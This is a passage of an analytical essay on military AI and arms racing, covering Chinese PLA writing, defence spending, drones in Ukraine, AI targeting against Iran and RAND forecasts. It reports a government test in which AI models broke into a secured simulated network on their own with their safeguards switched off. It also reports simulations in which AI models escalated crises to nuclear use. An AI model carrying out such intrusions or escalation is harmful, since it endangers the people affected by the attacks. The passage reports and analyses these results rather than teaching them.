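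Newmyer's most useful finding is that Chinese strategists wrote about the revolution as a "historic opportunity" to change the military balance with the United States, whereas the Soviet General Staff had seen it as an American advantage. Wang Baocun, then a senior colonel, called the revolution "a chance of a lifetime" in the *PLA Daily* in April 1998. He argued that information technology spreads easily and is hard to keep secret, so China could use what other countries invented. He also warned that China would "once again be discarded by history" if it missed the chance.

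Officers like Wang believed that China could gain a lot from the new technology and lose a lot by missing it. In the two-state model, the prospect of a large gain is a reason to race even against a rival that holds back, so Wang would still have had an argument for racing if Washington had offered reassurance.

But Richard Bitzinger judged in *China's Revolution in Military Affairs* (RSIS, Singapore, 2007) that the PLA had adopted the rhetoric of the RMA while following an ordinary "modernization-plus" path. Most of its ground forces were still traditional infantry, and command still ran strictly from the top down. He pointed out that a military does not need to believe in a revolution to want guided weapons, modern fighters and better intelligence. This is the main reason to doubt that American rhetoric had much effect on what China bought.

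Analysts at CNA, an American defence research organisation, think that American performance in the wars of the 1990s sharpened Chinese ideas about high-technology war, and that the RMA literature also gave Chinese theorists reason to reassess their own position. Nobody can completely separate the two influences, because officers have to interpret a war before they can learn from it. Chinese military presses published more than forty books that drew on the Gulf War. The writers could read what Americans were saying about the war, and may have learned from them to pay attention to the networks.

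### What happened to spending

Macrotrends' *China Military Spending/Defense Budget 1989-2024* gives a year-by-year series in current dollars. These are the figures for the years that matter here.

| Year | Spending, $ billion | Percent of GDP | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 11.3 | 2.45 | Tiananmen massacre |
| 1991 | 9.8 | 2.31 | Gulf War |
| 1993 | 12.4 | 1.93 | "High-technology" strategy |
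| 1995 | 12.4 | 1.69 | RMA enthusiasm; Taiwan crisis begins |
| 1997 | 15.7 | 1.63 | Lowest share of the decade |
| 1999 | 20.5 | 1.87 | Kosovo war |
| 2002 | 30.3 | 2.06 | Informatized warfare, by You Ji's date |
| 2004 | 37.9 | 1.94 | Informatized warfare, by Fravel's date |
| 2014 | 182.1 | 1.74 | Third Offset Strategy |
| 2020 | 258.0 | 1.76 | Xi Jinping endorses "intelligentization" |
| 2022 | 292.0 | 1.60 | Latest figure in the series |

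China devalued its currency in 1994, so military spending as a share of GDP is a better guide to effort than the dollar figures. That share fell after the Gulf War, while the army was studying the new way of fighting. It was still falling slowly in 1995 and 1996, when the revolution in military affairs (RMA) appeared in the *PLA Daily* nearly every week.

The one sustained rise came between 1997 and 2002, after the crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent aircraft carriers. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates serious modernisation from this crisis, because it showed that the PLA could not keep foreign forces out of a dispute over sovereignty. In 1998 Jiang also ordered the army to give up its businesses, and the government had to replace some of the lost income. Enthusiasm for the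 RMA may have added something, but the timing fits Taiwan and Kosovo better.

Since then, economic growth has accounted for most of the increase. By CSIS's figures, spending after inflation rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, or about 7 percent a year. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. Spending stayed at or below about 2 percent of GDP over that period. Growth explains how China could afford the increase, but not why it chose to keep spending the same share of GDP. A country that felt completely safe might have let the share fall.

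These totals are estimates. The Pentagon thought in 2002 that China might be spending four times its official budget, and in 2025 it put actual spending at 32 to 63 percent above the official figure. The totals also don't show the shift toward equipment, which rose from about a third of the official budget in the mid-2000s to 42.4 percent in 2024. The PLA cut 700,000 soldiers in two rounds that began in 1997 and 2003, and in 2015 it announced a cut of another 300,000. This shift from soldiers to equipment is roughly what Marshall advised the Pentagon to do in 1994. Belief in a military revolution is a plausible reason for it, but rising wages and a shrinking fear of invasion might well have led China to do the same anyway.

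### The Third Offset

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the American defence secretary, announced an effort to regain a military lead through robotics, autonomy and data. It became known as the Third Offset Strategy because the United States had twice used technology to make up for larger Soviet forces, first with nuclear weapons and then with stealth and precision weapons. American officials were describing a coming revolution with China in mind, before anyone had fought a war with the new weapons, so if such talk speeds up military build-ups, the effect should be visible in this case.

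Chinese analysts wrote hundreds of papers about the US Third Offset Strategy, and Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, found that they disagreed. Some called it a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race that favoured the United States. Others called it a hoax to cover American weaknesses. Still others took it at face value, as a plan to keep a technological lead and protect American allies. Fan, a retired PLA senior colonel, thought it reflected American anxiety about decline.

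The idea of a trap came partly from a reading of the Cold War. Newmyer found that some Chinese strategists, including Major General Xu Hezhen, believed Reagan's missile shield had helped defeat the Soviet Union by draining its economy. Podvig's evidence on Soviet spending does not support this, but the belief gave Chinese analysts a reason for restraint. Fan wrote that China and Russia would not "follow the track of the overturned cart", and he expected China to develop the technologies it needed most rather than match the Americans one for one.

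His reassurance deserves some suspicion. He was writing for an American university project with US Army funding, and an officer who wanted China to race would have had no reason to tell those readers. His priorities for China (aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare) also overlapped heavily with the American priorities he had just described.

Peter Wood's *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (2016) gives better evidence that the Third Offset did not start China's effort. Wood reported that Chinese policymakers were clearly reacting to it. But the PLA was still completing its version of the second offset, including its own satellite navigation system and the J-20 stealth aircraft, which had only just entered limited production. China was already funding research on lasers, railguns and quantum computing, and was investing heavily in AI.

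Other accounts give the Americans more influence. The introduction to the Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset*, the series that includes Wood's article, says China and Russia started "focused research programs" in response to the American plans. A Hoover Institution paper says, more modestly, that those plans "evidently intensified" China's search for new directions. Wood's evidence fits the Hoover paper's claim better.

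The Chinese vocabulary was also older than Hagel's speech. Intelligentized warfare is China's term for the stage after informatized warfare, in which AI is central to fighting. You Ji reported in 2004 that the PLA expected informatization to end in "intelligentization". China also changed its official strategy a few months before the speech. In a 2015 article for the Jamestown Foundation, *China's New Military Strategy*, Fravel dated the change to the summer of 2014 and said the stated reasons were disputes at sea and the growing role of information in war. He later concluded that the main purpose of the change was to justify reorganising the army.

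Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military writing, found more direct influence. Her 2017 article in The Strategy Bridge, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, reported that close study of American programmes, including the Third Offset, had shaped the PLA's first ideas about AI. She also found that PLA officers were deeply impressed in the spring of 2016 when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. PLA officers and researchers held workshops on the match, and influential strategists concluded that a machine might one day help to plan a war. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, warned in 2017, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

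The Third Offset's effect on China's overall military spending was too small to see. Spending in dollars grew by about 15 percent a year from 2010 to 2014 and by about 5 percent a year in the next three years, though exchange rates explain part of the slowdown. As a share of GDP, spending hardly changed. The American language probably influenced which uses of AI Chinese officers considered first and helped those who wanted money for AI make their case. It may have brought some research forward by a year or two, but nobody has published the internal documents that would show this. Taiwan, economic growth and the wars that China watched explain nearly all the rest of the build-up.

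### Chinese writing as evidence in Washington

Newmyer warned in 2010 that China's preparations for the RMA might provoke a response China did not expect. Part of that response came from Americans who read Chinese military writing.

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary and main architect of the Third Offset, later changed his account of its purpose. *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (The Diplomat, 2019) describes a report in which he and Greg Grant presented it as a way to disrupt China's own offset strategy. Their argument had some basis, because China had spent decades building missiles that could threaten American ships and bases. But China had built many of those missiles because of what American forces had done in Iraq and Kosovo and might do over Taiwan, so each government could now present its programmes as a response to the other's.

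Chinese terms also became evidence for Congress. In February 2017 Kania testified about intelligentized warfare to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told the same commission that Chinese scholars describe the current RMA as a "systems confrontation" that a side wins through "systems destruction warfare". That term mostly means breaking the links between an enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons, as American aircraft did to Iraq in 1991, though in English it sounds like a plan for annihilation.

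Translation makes other ordinary ideas sound strange. Fravel calls "informationization" an awkward translation of *xinxihua*, which more literally means applying information technology. The official English text of China's 2015 defence white paper uses "smart" where American analysts often write "intelligentized". In 1992, General Zhang Wannian used "assassin's mace" to mean an advanced weapon that could subdue an enemy. Kania notes that the Chinese term for "military revolution" can also mean an RMA, and that the PLA attaches little importance to the distinction.

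Selective quotation can do more harm than translation. In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, wrote about a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human minds. Kania's 2017 article attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers" but cited only Chen. Later that year she titled her report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, *Battlefield Singularity*. She has since written that she does not consider Chen's article official or entirely authoritative, though she has found similar views elsewhere. Someone who knows only the report's title could mistake one instructor's speculation for Chinese doctrine.

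Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation* begins with "Beijing's recent announcement" that AI would rewrite the nature of the revolution in military affairs. It then reports that Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher, considered Chinese academic writing on the subject "largely abstract and speculative".

The question is hard to answer partly because China has published so much commentary and so little policy. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the PLA has issued no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps its definitions vague, while Chinese strategists have published thousands of articles and reports. One of them, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, appeared on page 7 of the *PLA Daily* in January 2025, in a column that had run to more than seventy instalments by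 April 2023. Editors check such articles against party and military positions, so they show what the PLA allows officers to say but are weak evidence of what it has decided to do.

Dismissing the articles can be a mistake too. Fravel's later research shows that the Central Military Commission adopted a strategy for local wars in 1988 and a more ambitious one in January 1993. But Pillsbury warned that foreign scholars had been too quick to call "local war" China's official strategy, and PLA officers told him and Blasko in the mid-1990s that no such formal doctrine existed. China did not publish Jiang's speech announcing the 1993 strategy until 2006. The scholars were right in substance, and the officers were at best correct only about the word "doctrine".

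### Doubts inside the Chinese military

China's leaders clearly want AI in their armed forces. In 2020 Xi Jinping summed up the PLA's modernisation as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. The most common subject was the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and destroying it, which PLA authors want AI to speed up. A professor at the National University of Defense Technology wrote of creating a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

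These writers are less confident that the PLA can do it. They complain of scarce data, inadequate algorithms, and commanders who do not understand AI, and they worry about enemy hackers. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found similar worries about malfunctions, biased data, ethical problems and enemy manipulation in more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles.

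None of this measures what the PLA has in service. Wang and colleagues warn that the journals may not represent practice, and Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has reached Chinese forces. Procurement records studied by other researchers suggest that the programme is further along than most observers assume.

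Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keyword searches to count themes in the *PLA Daily*. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Articles insisting that a human commander make the final decision rose proportionally faster, from 45 to 153. Analysts who quote the newspaper on machine-speed war but ignore this theme give a misleading picture, although a keyword count cannot show whether officers believe what they write.

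Lim thinks Xi may be relying on AI to make up for officers he does not trust. By January 2026 Xi's purges had removed five of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Frightened officers have a reason to report that their units are readier than they are, and planning software that learns from such reports will overestimate readiness too. Systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those for finding targets, would be much less affected. Lim found *PLA Daily* articles on bad data and others on false reporting, but none that connected the purges to the quality of the data. He does not know whether PLA officers have missed the problem or can't discuss it in print.

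Chinese military writers still learn from American wars, and American slogans matter less once there is a war to study. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that in 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentator called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI in war.

Wang and colleagues found little in the Chinese writing about escalation or loss of control over AI, which Western writers discuss routinely. Of the gaps they found, this one bears most on an arms race because, as in the two-state model, a warning restrains both sides only if both believe it. Lim's caution applies here too, because Chinese officers may worry about things they do not publish. Wang and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese experts or officials should discuss these subjects with each other directly.

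## Is the claim that AI is revolutionising war overstated?

The *PLA Daily* commentator called the 2026 campaign against Iran a turning point for AI, and many people in the United States have made similar claims. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs (2023) that AI "has sparked a security revolution". The editors of the Modern War Journal (2026), published at West Point, wrote that AI, autonomous systems and drones "are reshaping combat today".

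Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went further in a 2024 essay. They argued that autonomous weapons and algorithms would dominate future wars, and compared the change to the arrival of the rifle. In the American Revolution, soldiers could fire a volley and charge before the enemy reloaded, but by the Civil War rifles fired too quickly and accurately for that. *Agentic Warfare*, by Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, makes the boldest claim. It says the first nation to make full use of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in military decisions "will shape the course of the 21st century".

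Some of these people stand to gain if governments believe them. Scale AI wants contracts, Schmidt has started a drone company, and Flournoy had advised the maker of a drone she praised in her article. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### The verdict in 2022

In December 2022, Daniels assessed AI against the four components of a military revolution that Krepinevich had set out thirty years earlier. He concluded that AI had not caused a revolution and probably would not soon.

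Daniels wrote that the technology was advancing quickly but unevenly. AI programs often failed outside the conditions they had trained on, and an enemy could fool them. The United States and China were both building AI into military equipment, but the best-known American projects, such as a drone to fly beside crewed fighters and a network to link the sensors and weapons of all the services, were at an early stage. Daniels found almost no progress on the other two components. American plans for future wars still relied on long-range fire and manoeuvre, in which AI played only a minor part, and neither country had reorganised its forces around AI.

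In a longer paper, *The "AI RMA"*, he judged that AI was more likely to complete the older precision-strike revolution than to start a new one. He also listed signs that would suggest a revolution was getting closer, including AI that soldiers could understand well enough to trust, reliable ways to test it, and official doctrine that built AI into training.

### Data and judgement

Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, make an economic case for scepticism in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They start from the observation that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information, such as what kind of vehicle appears in a photograph or when an engine part will fail. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the things they need to go with it become more valuable. Prediction needs good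 data and judgement about what matters. In their example from *The National Interest*, an AI program can predict whether it will rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

Firms like Amazon and FedEx record millions of similar deliveries and know what they want from each one. But armies fight rarely, against enemies who hide and lie, and often disagree about what would count as winning. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected AI to make military organisations more complicated and people more important in war. They also expected enemies to attack each other's data, and wars with AI to involve a lot of uncertainty and controversy.

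Their argument implies that AI should work well in supply and maintenance, where records are good and goals are clear. The US Air Force has had success using AI to predict repairs and plan refuelling. AI is most dangerous in tasks where the goal looks clear but the data are poor, because commanders are tempted to automate them too early.

Military data are often poor. Panter reports in *DoD's AI Balancing Act* that some firms have offered language models as immediate replacements for human intelligence analysts, although the models make things up and the Pentagon often lacks the large, clean datasets they need. For example, there are probably not yet enough data to trust a missile defence system larger than Israel's Iron Dome to run by itself.

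Enemies can deliberately degrade the data that military AI relies on. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes PLA training in "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to the other side's systems. They also practise noticing when their own systems are wrong.

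Experiments on nuclear crises show the need for judgement. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play 21 simulated crises, and in 95 percent of them at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Panter thinks such results are easy to misread. Panter and a colleague found that adding an instruction as simple as "be cautious" made models escalate much less. That is a good reason not to panic about Payne's result, but it also supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, because a person still has to decide how cautious the model should be, which is the hard part in a real crisis.

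Other sceptics accept that AI will change war a great deal but expect it to take a long time. *Engines of Power* (2021), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, compares AI to electricity. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, logistics and factories, and the countries with the strongest industry gained most. Ding and Dafoe thought forecasters paid too much attention to weapons such as AI-guided hypersonic missiles and badly underestimated how long the large effects would take.

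### Drones in Ukraine

Scholars were already arguing about drones before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Azerbaijan had beaten Armenia in 2020 with the help of Turkish and Israeli drones, and many commentators called it a new kind of war. Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli and three colleagues studied that war and the wars in Syria and Libya in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (International Security, 2022). They concluded that drones had not given attackers a general advantage, helped weak states beat strong ones, or ended close combat. A drone has to avoid radar and missiles like any other aircraft, and the drones in these wars did well mainly against air defences that were outdated or badly run.

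Stephen Biddle, who had argued that skill as much as technology won the 1991 Gulf War, took a similar view of Ukraine in a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, *Back in the Trenches*. Heavy tank losses don't necessarily mean that new weapons have made tanks obsolete. Russia had by then lost more than half the tanks it started with, but Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year, and armies went on using them successfully. Biddle also noted that results in Ukraine varied enormously while the weapons stayed much the same. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv and took back a large area in days. In the summer of 2023 they attacked deep, well-prepared defences in the south and gained very little. Both sides had drones in both battles, so he thought the defenders' preparation made the difference.

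The drones in the 2022 study were mostly the size of light aircraft, and a country might own a few dozen. Ukraine and Russia now use millions of small drones a year, many of them cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers into the target through a video link. The Republic of Agora (2025) calls this increase "a change in quantity that became a change in quality". Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment.

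The critics' argument about air defences is weak when applied to cheap drones, because a missile costs more than the drone it shoots down. Drones have also made it very dangerous to move vehicles within about ten kilometres of the front. The critics were right about the drones they studied, but their evidence no longer supports a claim as broad as their title.

Biddle's argument has held up better. Watling and Reynolds also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the skill of the crew, and that drones did most damage when they were used with artillery. The war has also remained slow. Arquilla, a long-time American defence analyst, credits Ukraine's drones with helping to hold Russian advances below the daily pace of the British army at the Somme in 1916. But drones may not be the main reason for the slow pace,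 because the armies of 1916 also advanced slowly without them.

Ukraine still needs soldiers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites the American general Matthew Ridgway, who warned in the 1950s against relying on air and naval forces because they looked cheap and easy. Only large numbers of infantry can control ground, and Ukraine has been short of them.

Drone warfare is also distinct from AI warfare, because people fly most of the drones, but AI's role is growing. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla writes that Ukraine makes many more drones than it has trained pilots for. One operator may therefore guide several drones into the area and choose targets, and software then flies each drone through the final attack. The software can also finish an attack when Russian jamming cuts the radio link, as it often does. Arquilla thinks this is the start of a "transformation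 in military affairs", in which swarms of drones will attack from all sides with no link to a human.

He may be right, but there is not yet enough evidence from Ukraine to tell, because software that steers a drone for the last part of its flight has replaced only a small part of what the pilot does. Since 2024 both armies have also avoided jamming by controlling drones through a thin optical fibre that trails back to the pilot. So far the war has provided clear evidence that cheap precision weapons matter in very large numbers, but only a little about what happens when machines choose their own targets.

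### The air war on Iran

AI had a much larger role in the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines video, radar, intercepted signals and other information to find and suggest targets. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that people could not have managed alone. Coalition aircraft hit 150 targets on the first day of the Gulf War in 1991.

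The comparison is rough because militaries count targets differently, and the pace of a campaign also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Still, a roughly sevenfold increase is large, and choosing and checking targets used to be one of the slowest parts of the work.

Arquilla argues that none of this worked. The bombing did not make Iran's government submit. On the first day, a strike on an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard base killed 150 people, 120 of them children. Reports blamed AI that relied on data from before the school opened a decade earlier. People approved the strike, but nobody checked it against recent satellite images. Over the following weeks, air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals.

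He blames the air force's obsession with speed. The campaign averaged about 500 targets a day, or just under three minutes each, and the air force hopes eventually to reach 1,000 an hour, or less than four seconds each. These averages exaggerate the problem, because hundreds of people can examine different targets at the same time, so each target can get more than three minutes' thought. But his main point holds, because people who must quickly approve a long list of machine suggestions are likely to accept most of them. The school case resembles the one that worried Goldfarb and Lindsay, in which the goal seems clear (hit the base) but the data are bad.

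Arquilla's larger argument is about strategic bombing, the attempt to win a war by attacking an enemy's homeland from the air. The United States flattened cities in North Korea, but the war ended in a draw. It dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, and lost. In Afghanistan in 2001, weeks of bombing did little until aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground. Air force generals have told him they hope AI will finally make strategic bombing work, and he thinks the war in Iran proves them wrong. He had already made this case in a New Statesman article, *In Iran, air power fails America once again*, before the war's outcome could be known.

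Arquilla is hard to dismiss as an enemy of new technology. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, he was among the writers who announced a new kind of war in 1993. In the same article, he praises AI for supporting troops, managing reconnaissance and flying fighters. In simulated dogfights in 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced American F-16 instructor in all five rounds.

Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* offers a good reply to his verdict on Iran, though it was not written to answer him. It points out that the United States used naval fire, a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy as well as air power. The combined result does not show how well any one of these worked, and the article considers it a mistake to credit or blame air power alone. Even the result was unclear, since by June, according to CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the two sides were in something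 like a ceasefire that both kept testing.

A second problem with Arquilla's argument is that he judges AI by whether the bombing made Iran submit, though by his own account bombing had almost never made anyone submit. AI might make a bombing campaign several times faster without making it more likely to change a government's mind. The war is strong evidence that AI can speed up finding and striking targets. It also suggests that speed makes some errors more likely, but it offers little support for the idea that whoever leads in AI will win.

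Iran had some AI help too. A Shanghai company, MizarVision, published free satellite pictures on which AI had labelled American aircraft and missile defences across the region. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a report that Iran later attacked several of the sites shown. Iran may have found them by other means, but if a much weaker state can get even part of this capability for free, a lead in AI may be worth less than Scale AI suggests.

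### Breaking into a simulated network

The most impressive recent result comes from cyber operations. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy, the institute's hardest hacking exercise, is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

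Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. These conditions matter when judging whether a stranger could do the same to a company with the public version.

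Safeguards matter less for a military, which could remove them from its own models. The lack of defenders in the test still matters. A real enemy monitors its networks, cuts off machines that behave strangely and rebuilds them afterwards, and the test does not show how the models would cope with that. A break-in also does not amount to a military effect. An attacker who gets into a power company still has to turn off the power at a useful moment and keep it off.

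*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) explains why cyber weapons have so far achieved much less in war than people predicted. Attackers could not be confident what their operations would do, had to work through complicated secrecy rules, and rarely had enough experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. The institute's result suggests that the shortage of experts may soon matter much less, since a government can run many copies of a model at once. Running more copies does not help much with the secrecy rules, and predicting effects may remain difficult because an attacker rarely has a full copy of the system it wants to break.

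There is also some evidence from real networks. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that researchers found hackers had used AI to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the test seriously, advising that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

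### Four competitions

The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, January 2026) looks at four competitions separately instead of asking whether AI will transform war as a whole: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains the study's reasoning in detail.

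They expect AI to favour quantity. They use the Lanchester square law, a First World War formula for battles in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. It defines a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

Suppose one side has 300 excellent robot fighters and the other has 950 cheap ones, and each excellent fighter is nine times as lethal. Under the square law, the first side's strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the second side's is 950², or 902,500. The cheap force wins with about 300 aircraft left. The figure of nine comes from the Me 262, a German jet of the Second World War that was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51. According to the RAND paper, this is probably close to the greatest advantage anyone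 could have over a capable enemy, and three times as many aircraft is enough to cancel it.

Large air forces used to be expensive, because every aircraft needed a trained pilot. The study estimates that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s, so a larger robotic force could cost less than a smaller crewed one.

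This result depends on the square law, though. Numbers count for less than the law predicts if only a few aircraft can fight at a time, or if the better ones can shoot from beyond the others' range and leave. The war in Ukraine is some evidence in favour of quantity, at least for small drones near the ground.

The study disputes the expectation that AI will make the battlefield transparent. It describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. It also notes that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case quickly.

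That second argument is weaker than it sounds. Computers handle many NP-hard problems well enough in practice, because the worst cases are rare or an approximate answer will do. The better argument is that no AI can analyse information it does not have, so an enemy who controls what the sensors pick up can still hide, as al-Qaeda fighters did from American troops in Operation Anaconda.

The RAND study expects AI to change command less than enthusiasts for either a single AI general or independent swarms do. Armies often use mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and local units decide how to reach it. The study expects this system to survive because its main purpose is to deal with headquarters and front-line units knowing different things, and AI does not remove that difference.

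On cyber, they were fairly optimistic about defence. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to protect everything, but AI could help programmers write software with many fewer flaws. They also warned that AI security tools would themselves become targets. The AI Security Institute's result, eleven months later, does not refute their optimism, because the gain they described comes only after organisations replace their old software. That will take years, and the attacking models already exist, so for now the advantage has probably moved towards the attacker.

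The study advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. It also warns that a military that simply adds AI to its existing ways of fighting will lose to a rival that rethinks them. Marshall said something similar about technology in the 1990s. These forecasts are based on models and history rather than tests, and they may overstate or understate AI's effect.

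### The same test in 2026

Daniels's four components give a different answer now from the one he reached in 2022.

| Component | Daniels in 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technological change | Fast but uneven | Clearly met in hacking and in finding targets |
| Military systems evolution | At an early stage | Met: armies use AI targeting and partly autonomous drones in war |
| Operational innovation | Almost none | Strong in Ukraine, weak in the United States |
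| Organisational adaptation | None | New drone branches in Ukraine and Russia; little elsewhere |

His doubts about the technology are the most outdated part of his argument. As he said, AI fails on bad data and can be deceived, and both are still true, but in 2022 no model could have broken into a well-secured network on its own. The equipment has also advanced, although the drones meant to fly beside American fighters are not yet a normal part of squadrons.

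The use of Maven in Iran looks very much like the future Daniels predicted. Since the Gulf War, American officers have wanted to connect sensors to weapons quickly, and AI has now helped them do it. Because this way of fighting is old, American air power in 2026 seems closer to completing the precision-strike revolution than to starting a new one.

Several American writers agree that the United States is buying military AI before working out how to use it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI We Cannot Deploy* (2026) argues that the country is "buying an army it cannot command". The air force published a doctrine note on AI in 2025, one of the signs Daniels told readers to watch for, but Arquilla found that it contained very little about how to fight. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College, describes an "adaptation gap" and warns that enemies who field autonomous systems faster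 could wear down any American lead in a long war.

The US military is experimenting with AI and robotic systems, but a course and some trials are a long way from reorganising a force. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how officers at Nellis Air Force Base asked an AI system in 2025 to draw up possible plans for a military operation. In 2026 the army started a course at Fort Benning on leading robotic and autonomous systems.

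Ukraine has gone furthest. It made drone forces a separate branch of its military in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Ukrainian soldiers have invented new ways to attack, supply and defend, and have changed them every few months as the Russians responded. Drone warfare there comes close to having all four components, and it partly meets Hundley's stricter definition, since massing tanks for an attack in the open has become nearly impossible. But most of that revolution came from cheap electronics and human pilots, so AI would be extending an existing revolution if it took over more of the flying and the choice of targets.

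The critics' argument about timing has weakened the most. Ding and Dafoe may still be right that the largest effects will come slowly and through industry, but AI went from attacking a weakly defended test network to attacking a well-secured one in less than a year. Critics who still say military AI is too immature to matter are relying on evidence from before 2025.

The critics' argument about people and organisations has held up well. Lindsay (2023) warned that military automation could cause "unappreciated human suffering in chronic limited conflicts", and Iran has been a fair example so far. Enemies still hide, infantry still have to hold ground, and a government that bombs faster still needs clear aims. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026, similarly argues that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit to a country without a theory of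 how to turn better AI into victory.

"AI is revolutionising war" combines several claims, so *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues for discussing each use separately. The claim may soon be true of cyber operations and is partly true of air targeting, but for land war it is mostly a forecast. When people treat these as one claim, they can use evidence from one area, such as a hacking test, to justify spending in another, such as buying tanks without crews.

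Whether the claim is true also does not determine whether it makes states race. The ICBM did change war, but the United States still bought more than it needed because it believed there was a missile gap. In the two-state model, a government has reason to race if it thinks a technology has more than a one-in-five chance of being decisive. After the events of 2026, few defence ministries would put the chance for AI below one in five, even if they agreed with most of what the critics say.

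## Are states arms racing in military AI, and has the language helped to cause it?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that states were not arms racing in military AI. People on both sides of the debate over military AI were already using the phrase "arms race". In 2015 AI researchers who feared autonomous weapons (weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval) warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with them, an arms race was "virtually inevitable". In 2020 Will Roper, who ran weapons buying for the US Air Force, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

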